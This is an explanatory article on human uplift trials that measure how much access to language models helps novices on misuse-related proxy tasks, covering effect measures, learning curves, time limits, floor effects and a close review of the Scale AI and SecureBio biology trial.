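# How inexperienced participants and short time limits affect human trials of AI misuse uplift

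## What a human uplift trial measures

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give them the same task. One group can use the internet and a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), while the other can use only the internet. Uplift is the improvement in performance that access to the model causes. Some trials concern programming, law or teaching, while others concern misuse, such as whether a model would help someone prepare a biological attack or break into a computer network. AI companies draw on the results of misuse trials when they decide how to release a model. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies. They call the name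 a misnomer because not every study finds that people do better with AI.

Developers also test models in ways that need no control group. Benchmarks put a fixed set of questions to the model alone, and in red-teaming, testers try to draw dangerous output from it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that a red-teaming exercise typically ends once harmful text appears, and that its organisers rarely compare that text with what a motivated person could have found with a search engine. Uplift trials are designed to make that comparison. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists controlled trials as the usual way to study a model's effect on human abilities.

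### One trial from recruitment to result

Before releasing a model, a company may need to know whether it would help an untrained person plan dangerous laboratory work. Testing this directly would be unethical, so researchers use a proxy task, which is a harmless task that requires similar knowledge. Success on a proxy task does not always predict success on the dangerous task.

Once an ethics board has approved the plan, the researchers advertise at universities and on social media and accept 200 adults who know little biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited in much the same way for the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, and turned away anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Like Hong and colleagues, the imagined researchers give everyone a short lesson in using language models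 before telling anyone which group they will join.

A computer then randomly assigns 100 volunteers to the model arm, which has the model and the internet, and 100 to the control arm, which has only the internet. Random assignment should make the arms alike on average in intelligence, motivation and everything else, so a gap in results too large to be explained by chance must come from the model. The control arm's laptops block chatbots and search engines' AI summaries. Each volunteer works for six hours and submits a written plan. Specialists grade the plans without knowing which arm they came from, using a rubric and pass mark that the researchers set in advance. The volunteers know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations of AI can affect how they perform.

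Seventeen people in the model arm pass and 5 in the control arm. Those counts include everyone assigned to each arm, even a volunteer who tried the model twice and went back to a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 recommendations for such trials, makes this "intention-to-treat" count the primary analysis. If researchers instead dropped the half-hearted users from one arm only, the arms would no longer be alike. But the result is the effect of *offering* the model to these volunteers, averaged over skilled and unskilled users.

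Real trials vary in design. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attack planning. One group planned with the model from the start and another without it. A third planned without the model on the first day, then used it to revise the same plan on the second. This design separates the model's effect on creating a plan from its effect on improving one, since the two may differ.

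### Three ways to state the result

The risk ratio is the success rate in the model arm divided by the rate in the control arm. With rates of 17% and 5%, it is 3.4. The percentage-point difference is the model arm's rate minus the control arm's, which is 12 points. The odds ratio is the odds of success in the model arm divided by the odds in the control arm, where the odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The odds are 17/83 (about 0.205) in the model arm and 5/95 (about 0.053) in the control arm, so the odds ratio is about 3.9.

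All three figures are correct, and they can diverge a good deal further, as the second and third rows of this table show.

| Control arm | Model arm | Risk ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 3.4 | 12 points | 3.9 |
| 50% | 62% | 1.2 | 12 points | 1.6 |
| 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.4 | 1.2 points | 3.4 |

If a thousand people attempted the task, the model would add 120 successes in each of the first two rows but only 12 in the third, even though the first and third rows have the same risk ratio. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare. When success is more common, the odds ratio is further from 1, so reading it as "times more likely" overstates the effect.

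In the abstract of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without. But in the body of the paper, they give the same 4.16 an odds-ratio confidence interval and put the adjusted accuracies at about 5% without a model and just over 17% with one, which makes the risk ratio closer to 3.4. Gupta and colleagues repeat the figure in their survey of earlier work as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy.

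Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it, because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a wholly new capability. But a score of zero does not establish that unaided people cannot do the task, since 0 passes out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The ratio is also unstable when its denominator is small. In the imagined trial, the risk ratio would be 5.7 if 3 people in the control arm had passed instead of 5, and 2.1 if 8 had passed. The original result is also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals, by the usual approximation, of about 1.3 to 8.9 for the risk ratio and about 3 to 21 points for the difference.

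### What counts as uplift

Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, uses it in a similar sense for CBRN weapons but doesn't define how to measure it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human.

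Researchers also differ on how much uplift matters. Gupta and colleagues call a gain "material" only if it is statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, is at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appears both when people create plans and when they revise them. Vaccaro and colleagues favor lenient corrections, arguing that strict ones can hide real risks, and give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns. In a loose comparison, the imagined trial's 12-point gain would meet Gupta and colleagues' size threshold, but its risk ratio of 3.4 would fall short of the fivefold example.

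In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) make the more basic objection that uplift is too poorly defined to measure as it stands. They would start by specifying the actor, the motive and the resources, and would describe how AI changes what people do instead of testing for uplift as a single yes or no. In their pilot, the model gave volunteers false details about the laboratory equipment and confused them, which a pass rate alone would not have shown.

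### Two kinds of novice

Most misuse trials recruit "novices", a term that conflates inexperience in the subject with inexperience in using AI. A subject novice has little training in the field of the task, however much they have used AI. Researchers choose such people on purpose. For their biological scenario, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one relevant college course but not to have finished a degree in the field. They reasoned that a person with no training could not act on the model's guidance, while an expert might not need it. They have in mind an attacker between the two, who is close enough to success that a model's help could matter.

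Inexperience with the models is separate from inexperience with the subject. Model-use skill is how well a person gets useful help from a model by asking, supplying context, checking answers and following up. It is the human side of what AI evaluators call elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A programmer who has used language models every day for three years but has never been in a laboratory is a subject novice with high model-use skill, while a retired laboratory technician who has never used a chatbot is the reverse. An untrained attacker may therefore be good at using AI, and someone who intends to misuse a model has good reason to practise.

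A practitioner at an AI company, interviewed by Paskov and colleagues, expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. This is an opinion, not a measurement, but it suggests why participants' experience with AI matters in a trial.

Researchers have handled participants' experience with language models inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues defined novices only by their biology background, and some of them had experience writing prompts and evaluating models. Gupta and colleagues asked participants about their experience with language models and tried to balance it across their groups. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't raise anyone's skill. If half of each group are beginners, the trial gives a sound estimate for a population in which half are beginners. Training participants beforehand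 does raise their skill, though by an uncertain amount. Hong and colleagues gave four hours of training and still concluded that their study might underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve.

### Why trials are short and take whoever will come

The people whom misuse trials are meant to model don't volunteer for them, so researchers recruit students and professionals instead. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees relied mainly on convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to reach through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations. Budgets limit the choice further. One interviewee who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Grading is also expensive. In the Amazon study, each plan needed four to six specialist evaluations.

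Ethics boards and safety rules limit what volunteers may do, and volunteers are free to leave, so a trial can't require the months of single-minded effort that an attacker might put in. Commercial deadlines also push towards shorter trials, because developers usually publish their safety tests when they release a model, and a large human study can take months to plan, run and analyse. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), describes teams running and reviewing these safety tests under intense time pressure.

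Short trials also have scientific advantages. The longer a trial lasts, the more likely the developer is to update the model partway through. Longer trials in more natural settings give control participants more chances to secretly use a chatbot or pick up tips from the other arm. A short session in a supervised room avoids most of these problems but is less like real use.

Some researchers try to allow for the short time limit when they grade. In the Amazon study, sessions lasted six hours on the first day and four on the second. The researchers told technical graders that a real adversary might have weeks or months, and asked them not to mark a plan down for being terse if the participant could probably have supplied the detail. This compensates for the lack of time to write, but not for the lack of time to learn, to notice that the model was wrong, or to start again.

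### Thresholds and the cost of an underestimate

Trial results matter outside journals because several developers have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus among companies on a core threshold for biology. OpenAI's version, as quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, sets the "High" level at a model that can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it compares the model's assistance with the tools available in 2021. The definition doesn't require the novice to be new to AI. It also concerns the help a model *can* give such a person, whereas a trial records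 the help its participants actually got.

A developer can rely on a finding of little uplift instead of safeguards. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. If a trial underestimates uplift, a developer may release a dangerous model with protections meant for a harmless one. An overestimate can burden a useful product with needless restrictions, but Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a danger the worse error in this field. They ask for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. They also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, because small trials often find no significant difference even when a real one exists. An equivalence test is stricter because it requires evidence that the effect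 lies within bounds fixed beforehand.

OpenAI has at times reversed the burden of proof. In 2026, it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a model, so it did not wait for proof that the model had them.

A trial's confidence interval expresses the uncertainty about people like its volunteers, working for the hours they had. With ten thousand such volunteers the interval would be very narrow, but it would still describe an afternoon's work by people with ordinary skill at using models. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that studies confuse how good people are at using AI for a task now with how well they would do if the developer released the model and people then became much better at using it over the next few years. The second is usually the one that matters for safety. Interpreting a published trial therefore requires knowing whether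 it measured the uplift a typical participant gets in the time allowed or the uplift a determined attacker could get, and how much the two differ.

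## How limited skill and limited time change the measured effect

Inexperience with language models lowers every measure of uplift, while a short deadline lowers some measures and raises others. A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why.

### Skill that grows with use

Let e be the share of the model's possible help that a user obtains. Someone with e = 0 would do just as well without the model, and someone with e = 1 gets everything it could offer on the task. Suppose that e starts at e_0, rises with hours of use and levels off at e_max. The simplest assumption is that the user closes the same fraction of the remaining gap in every hour, which gives

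e(t) = e_max − (e_max − e_0) exp(−t/τ)

where t is the hours of use and τ sets the pace. After τ hours, the user has closed 63% of the original gap.

Participants work on the task throughout the trial, so their results depend on the average of e over the whole period more than on its final value. Integrating e(t) from 0 to T and dividing by T gives the average over a trial of T hours:

average e = e_max − (e_max − e_0) × (τ/T) × [1 − exp(−T/τ)]

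For example, a beginner who starts at 0.3 and can reach 0.9, with τ equal to 20 hours, averages about 0.37 in a five-hour trial. Here τ/T is 4 and the square bracket is about 0.22, so the calculation is 0.9 − 0.6 × 4 × 0.22. Over 156 hours, the length of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (39 sessions of four hours), the beginner averages about 0.82. A practised user who starts at 0.7 averages 0.72 over five hours and 0.87 over 156. Earlier practice therefore nearly doubles the help a person gets in the five-hour trial but adds only about 6% in the longer one, because the beginner has time to learn during it.

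Suppose that perfect use of the model would raise the success rate on a task from 10% to 40%, and that the gain is proportional to e. Beginners would then succeed about 21% of the time in the short trial and 35% in the long one. The short trial would measure a gain of 11 percentage points instead of 30, and a risk ratio of 2.1 instead of 4. If the hardest step comes at the end of the task, the short trial would underestimate the gain slightly less, because a beginner's e reaches 0.43 by the fifth hour.

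The formula also assumes a particular shape for the learning curve. Psychologists have proposed that the diminishing returns in learning follow either an exponential curve, like this one, or a power law, which flattens much more slowly. *Mathematical model bridges disparate timescales of lifelong learning* (2022) derives the exponential curve from the assumption that the speed of learning depends only on how much the learner has left to learn. If the speed also depends on elapsed time, the result is a power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) attributes the difference to how often each kind of situation comes up. The share of situations not yet mastered shrinks exponentially when all kinds are equally common, but follows a power law when there is a long tail of rare ones.

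Learning to use a chatbot probably has such a tail. Most people find out within an hour that they can paste in an error message, but they may need months to learn to recognise a particular kind of confident mistake. A power-law curve can match the beginner's curve at the start and at five hours, with the remaining gap then shrinking roughly with the square root of time. Its average over five hours is still 0.37, but its average over 156 hours is 0.69 instead of 0.82. Researchers could hardly tell the two curves apart in a trial lasting a few hours, yet the curves imply quite different gains for an attacker who practises for months.

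### A deadline and two speeds

Now suppose that skill plays no part and the model only makes people faster. Within each arm, everyone still working always has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, so completion times follow an exponential distribution. The average time to finish is 40 hours without the model and 20 hours with it. If the trial stops after L hours, the share who have finished is 1 − exp(−L/40) in the control arm and 1 − exp(−L/20) in the model arm.

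Setting a deadline turns a question about time into a yes-or-no question. *auton-survival* (2022), a software package for analysing how long events take to happen, calls the resulting quantity "risk at time". Its value depends heavily on the deadline:

| Time limit | Control arm | Model arm | Risk ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 12% | 22% | 1.9 | 10 points | 2.1 |
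| 28 hours | 50% | 75% | 1.5 | 25 points | 3.0 |
| 100 hours | 92% | 99% | 1.1 | 8 points | 13 |
| 200 hours | 99.3% | almost 100% | 1.01 | 0.7 points | 149 |

The model doubles people's speed in every row, but the three measures of its effect change differently as the time limit lengthens. If x is the share of the control arm that has not finished by the deadline, the unfinished share of the model arm is x², because people in that arm work twice as fast. The risk ratio is (1 − x²)/(1 − x) = 1 + x, which falls from 2 towards 1. The percentage-point difference is x − x², which peaks at 25 points when half the control arm has finished, at about 28 hours. The odds ratio is 1 + 1/x, which keeps rising.

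Whether short trials underestimate uplift therefore depends on the measure. In this example, the five-hour trial's percentage-point difference is less than half the largest in the table, but its risk ratio is the highest and the closest to the true doubling of speed. *Population attributable fraction*, a paper on estimating numbers of deaths, gives the general formula for converting a ratio of speeds (a hazard ratio, in medical statistics) into a risk ratio over a fixed period, and notes that the two ratios are close when events are rare.

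Still, the short trial's ratio isn't the right number for every purpose. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* warns against reading a ratio of rates as a ratio of risks, because patients and doctors usually want to know the chance of an event within a stated period, such as five years. Similarly, people who assess misuse need to know how many attackers would succeed in the months they have, and a doubling of speed could mean many more successes or hardly any more.

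A long deadline can hide a real effect. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* gives the example of six smokers and six non-smokers followed for a year. One person in each group dies, so the risk ratio is 1, even though the smoker died after six months and the non-smoker after twelve. Similarly, someone who compared only pass rates after 200 hours would conclude that the model made no difference, even though it had halved the time people needed.

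One remedy is to compare times as well as pass rates. *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (2025) defines an effect as the difference in restricted mean survival time, which is the average time to an event, with anyone who has not had the event by a fixed horizon counted as having taken exactly that long. In medicine the event is often death, but in an uplift trial it is success, so a shorter time means more uplift. In the example, the model reduces the average from 39.7 hours to 20.0 with a 200-hour horizon, but by only 17 minutes with a five-hour horizon. Hong and colleagues used this measure and found that the model arm succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, even though the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance.

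Researchers must also decide how to count attempts that run out of time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a computer-based biology test that the company's model took without human help, with a limit of two and a half hours per attempt. The model passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed, or 82%. Reflection excluded two others that reached the time limit, and counting them as failures would have given 77%. In an uplift trial, this choice can erase the measured difference between the arms. If researchers dropped everyone who ran out of time in the example above, both arms would have a success rate of 100%, because only finishers would remain.

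### Floor effects

In the example so far, a lucky participant can finish in the first few minutes. Real tasks have preliminaries, such as working out what the task involves and getting the right materials. Suppose these take everyone ten hours, and the clock in the formulas starts afterwards. Any trial of ten hours or less then has no successes in either arm, however much the model would have helped later. Because of this floor effect, the trial could not detect uplift of any size, so its result is not evidence that uplift is small. Even at twelve hours, the rates are only 5% and 10%, a gap that a trial with 100 people in each arm would probably fail to distinguish from chance.

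The preliminaries may take longer in one arm than in the other. If the model cuts them to five hours, a ten-hour trial has a success rate of 22% in the model arm and zero in the control arm, so the risk ratio is infinite. If people with the model need 15 hours because they must also learn to use it, a 15-hour trial has successes only in the control arm, and the model arm does not catch up until 20 hours. A short trial of beginners could therefore make a useful model appear to hinder them. Some evidence suggests that models shorten the preliminaries. Hong and colleagues found that participants with models were more likely to start each task and made their first requests for materials sooner, although they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the control arm.

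A pass mark that is too high has the same effect as a deadline that is too early. Suppose the model raises everyone's ability by half a standard deviation, a moderate gain. If the pass mark is two standard deviations above the control arm's average, 2% of the control arm and 7% of the model arm pass. If the mark is midway between the two arms' averages, 40% and 60% pass. With 100 people per arm, a trial would detect the gain about four times in five with the midway mark but would usually miss it with the higher one.

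Floor effects make results uncertain without necessarily making them too low. In the example without preliminaries, a five-hour trial with 100 people per arm would have about 12 successes without the model and 22 with it. The risk ratio would be about 1.8, but its 95% confidence interval would run from just under 1 to 3.5, so the researchers could not rule out that the model had no effect. With a 28-hour limit, the ratio would be lower, at 1.5, but the evidence of an effect would be stronger because the interval would run from 1.2 to 1.9.

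Long trials can have the same problem if the task is hard enough. In the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, only 4 of 77 people in the model arm and 5 of 76 in the control arm completed the main sequence of tasks, which left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers tracked how far each person got, the model arm was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. Some of the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend measuring parts of a task for this reason. But partial progress is a weaker guide to danger than completion, because a person who gets further may still be stuck at a later step that the model cannot help with. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a pilot study to check for floor and ceiling effects, which lets researchers change the task or the deadline before the trial begins.

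### The average user and the best user

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone within an arm is equally capable. Suppose instead that 80% of the model arm gain no benefit from the model and succeed at the control arm's rate of 10%, while the other 20% know how to use it and succeed 40% of the time. The model arm's overall success rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%. The trial's overall risk ratio is 1.6 and the difference is 6 percentage points, compared with a ratio of 4 and a difference of 30 percentage points for the skilled users alone.

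The trial's ratio of 1.6 would mislead a developer worried about the skilled fifth. Paskov and colleagues point out that policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour rather than average effects. McCaslin and colleagues observe that threat models often involve highly motivated and persistent people, and suggest paying trial participants in a way that produces similar motivation. An attacker can also try more than once. On Reflection's biology test, the model passed 82% of its completed attempts, but given three attempts at each of the ten problems, it solved all ten at least once.

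The ratio of 4 is correct only if the skilled users would succeed 10% of the time without the model. But people who are good with chatbots may also be better at searching the internet and solving problems generally. Suppose they would succeed 20% of the time unaided and everyone else 7.5%, which still makes the control arm's average 10%. The model then only doubles the skilled users' chances, from 20% to 40%. A researcher who divided that 40% by the control arm's average would get 4, twice the true ratio.

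To avoid this error, researchers can measure every participant's skill at using models before randomisation, then compare skilled users who have the model with skilled users who don't. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends collecting such data at the start and names experience with AI and expertise in the subject as the characteristics most likely to change the effect. Zhang and colleagues instead plot the scores of the top half of each group alongside the averages. This compares the strong performers in each group, but it selects them by their results, so the top half includes some people who were lucky.

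Comparing subgroups takes a much larger trial than measuring the overall effect. With 100 people per arm in the original example, each arm has 20 skilled users, and about 8 succeed in the arm with the model and 2 in the arm without it. Even this fourfold gap gives a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether an effect differs between groups needs about four times the sample needed to detect the effect itself. Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect differed between people with more and less prior experience of language models, using the one task that enough people completed, and found no significant difference (p = 0.12). In a trial of 153 people, that result is compatible with either no difference or a large one.

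*Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a secondary estimate of the effect on people who use the model when given access. If 20% of the model arm use it, and access alone has no effect, researchers can divide the 6-point average effect by 0.2 to recover the 30-point effect on users. This corrects for people who don't use the model, but not for people who use it badly. If everyone in the model arm used it but only a fifth asked good questions, the corrected estimate would still be 6 points.

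The risk ratio and the percentage-point gain can also rank groups with different levels of expertise differently. If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 5% for novices and from 50% to 70% for specialists, the risk ratio is 5 for the novices and 1.4 for the specialists, but the specialists gain 20 points and the novices only 4. A group that already succeeds half the time cannot have a risk ratio above 2. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes a similar point about states and other well-resourced groups, which may gain less in relative terms, although a modest improvement matters more in their hands. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

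### When the control arm catches up

In the time-limit example, lengthening the trial increases the measured uplift in percentage points up to 28 hours, then reduces it, because everyone eventually finishes and the control arm catches up. This is a reason not to assume that a patient attacker gains more from a model than an impatient one. Someone with a year may be able to learn from textbooks what a chatbot would have explained in a week, in which case the model saves time but does not change the outcome.

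The argument fails if some people would never finish without the model. Suppose only 30% of the control arm could ever complete the task, against 60% of the model arm, and those who can do so work at the same speeds as before. The difference now peaks at 34 percentage points after about 55 hours and settles at 30, while the risk ratio falls from 4 and levels off at 2. If almost nobody could ever succeed unaided, the difference would keep growing with time. The direction of the error therefore depends on whether the model speeds up work that people could do anyway or lets them do work they otherwise couldn't.

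Zhang and colleagues provide some direct evidence, because they asked participants for their best answers at regular intervals, over as long as 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. On most of the tests, the model arm's scores rose over time while the control arm's hardly moved. The main exception was a long task for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. On that task, the two arms scored about the same and the model arm's scores declined slightly. On the whole, this is evidence against the control arm catching up quickly. But 13 hours is short compared with an attacker's timetable, and most of the people who did the written tests were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. A control participant on those terms who has run out of ideas has less reason to keep looking than an attacker does.

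The model arm also improves with practice, which works against the catch-up. To put the two together, suppose that a user's speed is 1 + 2e times the control arm's, so that perfect use triples it. (The halved completion time in the earlier example corresponds to e = 0.5.) The share of the model arm that finishes within L hours is then

1 − exp[−(L/40) × (1 + 2 × average e)]

with the average taken from the learning formula. The table compares beginners, who start at 0.3 and learn as they go, with practised users, who have already reached 0.9.

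| Time limit | Control arm | Beginners with the model | Practised users with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| 28 hours | 50% | 78% | 86% |
| 200 hours | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Inexperience lowers the measured gain most in the short trial, where beginners gain 8 points and practised users would gain 18. By 28 hours the gains are 28 and 36 points, and by 200 hours both groups gain the same amount. Learning also slightly changes the earlier result about risk ratios, because the beginners' ratio rises from 1.6 to just under 1.7 at about ten hours before it starts to fall.

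Suppose a developer runs a five-hour trial with beginners but is worried about practised attackers who have 28 hours. The trial gives a risk ratio of 1.7. The true ratio for the attackers is also 1.7, because the short deadline raises the ratio by about as much as inexperience lowers it. Inexperience and the short deadline both lower the other two measures. The percentage-point difference is 8 in the trial and 36 for the attackers, and the odds ratio is 1.8 in the trial and 6 for the attackers. If the attackers had 200 hours instead, the trial would overstate their gain on both the risk ratio and the percentage-point difference, since nearly all of them would succeed without the model.

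## People using a model compared with the model alone

Researchers cannot directly observe e, the share of a model's possible help that a user obtains, but they can give the model alone the same task they give participants. If the model alone scores higher than participants who use it, this is the most direct sign that they leave help unused, because they could have had a better answer than the one they submitted.

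### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

In February 2026, Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a trial that includes this comparison. Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and with the internet alone. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, under only one of these conditions.

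| Task set | Type of task | Time limit | Tasks | People per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Choose every correct statement | 1.5 hours | 60 | 2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Choose every correct statement | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Choose every correct statement | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | Choose one answer | 1.5 hours | 28 | 2 |
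| Humanity's Last Exam | Short questions | 4 hours | 18 | 1 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding | 5 hours | 3 | 15 |
| World Class Biology | Short written answers | 6 hours | 20 | 2 |
| Long-Form Virology | Design task in six parts | 13 hours | 1 | 15 |

These figures imply that the ten people in the first group made nearly 400 attempts, or about 40 each. Some participants already had experience with models, and the first group had two months to improve. But the published procedure ends when a participant submits an answer and includes no step where they learn whether it was right.

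The alternating design controls for differences between people, but someone who learned some biology from a chatbot on one question could use it on the next question they answered without one. This would raise the control scores and shrink the measured uplift. Participants also varied in how inexperienced they were in biology. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own reports of their backgrounds, and one control participant's notes mention drawing on past wet-lab work.

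Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts without models scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets that experts also took. The exception was the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. However, experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90.

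On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the 25.3% scored by novices using models. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices using models scored 42.2%. If a model's own score is the most it could help a novice achieve, these figures set an upper limit on e, the share of the possible gain that the novices obtained. If the control arm had scored zero, e would be about half on the molecular biology test (25.3/49.2) and 70% on LAB-Bench. Any higher control score would make e smaller.

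On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices using models scored 41.3%, about the same as the average model alone (41.1%), so they had not failed to use the models' help on every task set. The best model alone scored highest on most task sets, but to match it, participants had to work out which of several models was best as well as use it skilfully.

### Two exceptions and some criticisms

On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines, novices with models scored 27.8%. Models alone averaged 10.7%, and the best scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on less structured questions. The evidence for this is thin because, with only 18 questions, the lead over the best model amounts to about one question. A few participants also found questions from this set posted in full online, so the researchers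 stopped collecting data on it early.

Everyone doing the long virology task had the key paper, so a model probably could not save them much searching. The control arm scored 58.2% and the model arm 53.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The task is also a poor measure of how much of a model's help participants failed to use. Two of the four models that the researchers tested alone refused most or all of the requests, and each refusal counted as zero, which pulled the models' average below the participants' scores. The participants' instructions also left out a section worth three of the ten marks on the last part, so graders marked people and models against different lists.

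On one of the three coding tasks, the model arm scored 77.8% and the control arm 16.7%. The model arm also did significantly better on the second. Everyone in both arms scored zero on the third, and because of this floor effect, the uplift on that task is unknown.

The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, which its author drafted with help from a chatbot, argues that the headline result is stronger than the evidence supports. It objects that 17% is still a low score, that only the long virology task was clearly sensitive, and that the sample was small and mixed. The post is a weak source, but readers can check these points against the paper. The scores are low partly because the marking was strict. On three of the task sets, an answer counted only if it included every correct statement, and no others, from a list of four to ten. A person guessing at random would succeed one time in 16 with four statements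 and one in 1,024 with ten. The small sample is a more serious problem, because hundreds of the answers came from the same ten people, whose habits with chatbots may not be typical.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusions. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, calls the trial a human benchmark study. The trial tested knowledge, reasoning and design on a computer, where a model can supply the whole answer. In a laboratory, a person still has to carry out the work, so there is no equivalent score for the model alone.

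### What the half-hourly answers imply

Zhang and colleagues had participants submit their best answer so far every 30 minutes. On most task sets, the group using a model improved over time while the control group barely changed. Scale AI wrote in its own summary of the trial that the advantage often grew as people spent longer on a task.

If the researchers had stopped everyone at the first checkpoint, they would have found less uplift on these task sets, both in percentage points and as a risk ratio, because only the model arm's score rose after that. If the model had merely made people faster, the risk ratio would have fallen as the deadline lengthened, so it seems more likely that the model helped with questions the control arm could not answer in the time available. A half-hour trial would still have detected the effect, since the model arm's answers on the three tests that asked for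 every correct statement were closer to the right ones at every checkpoint.

The growth in uplift comes from tasks much shorter than 13 hours, the longest of the time limits that the paper describes as ample. Four of the eight task sets had a limit of 90 minutes, which allows three checkpoints. The tasks that Zhang and colleagues name as having rising scores had limits between 1.5 and 6 hours. On the only 13-hour task, the model arm's scores fell slightly. The trial is therefore evidence that an hour can be too short, but much weaker evidence about the difference between a day and a month.

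Participants could also stop early if they thought they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, which makes the curves harder to interpret. Suppose ten people start a question and three have the right answer after half an hour, for a score of 30%. Four of the others then give up. If the next average includes only the six people still working, it rises to 50% although nobody has changed an answer. If people who are satisfied with a correct answer leave first, the average falls instead.

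Carrying each person's last answer forward avoids that distortion but creates another. Once someone stops, their score cannot improve, so the curve flattens even if more work would have helped. A flat control curve may therefore mean that extra time is useless without a model, or only that discouraged people stopped working. Early stopping could hide improvement in the model arm in the same way, so the curves do not show whether a longer trial would have found more uplift or less.

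### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

Participants in the Scale AI trial were given a complete question that they could paste into a model. People with a problem of their own must first decide what to tell the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom did this.

Each participant read one or two scenarios and imagined having the symptoms. They then named the medical conditions that might be relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever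 they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, which worked without the chatbot. But the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, so e was below zero by that measure.

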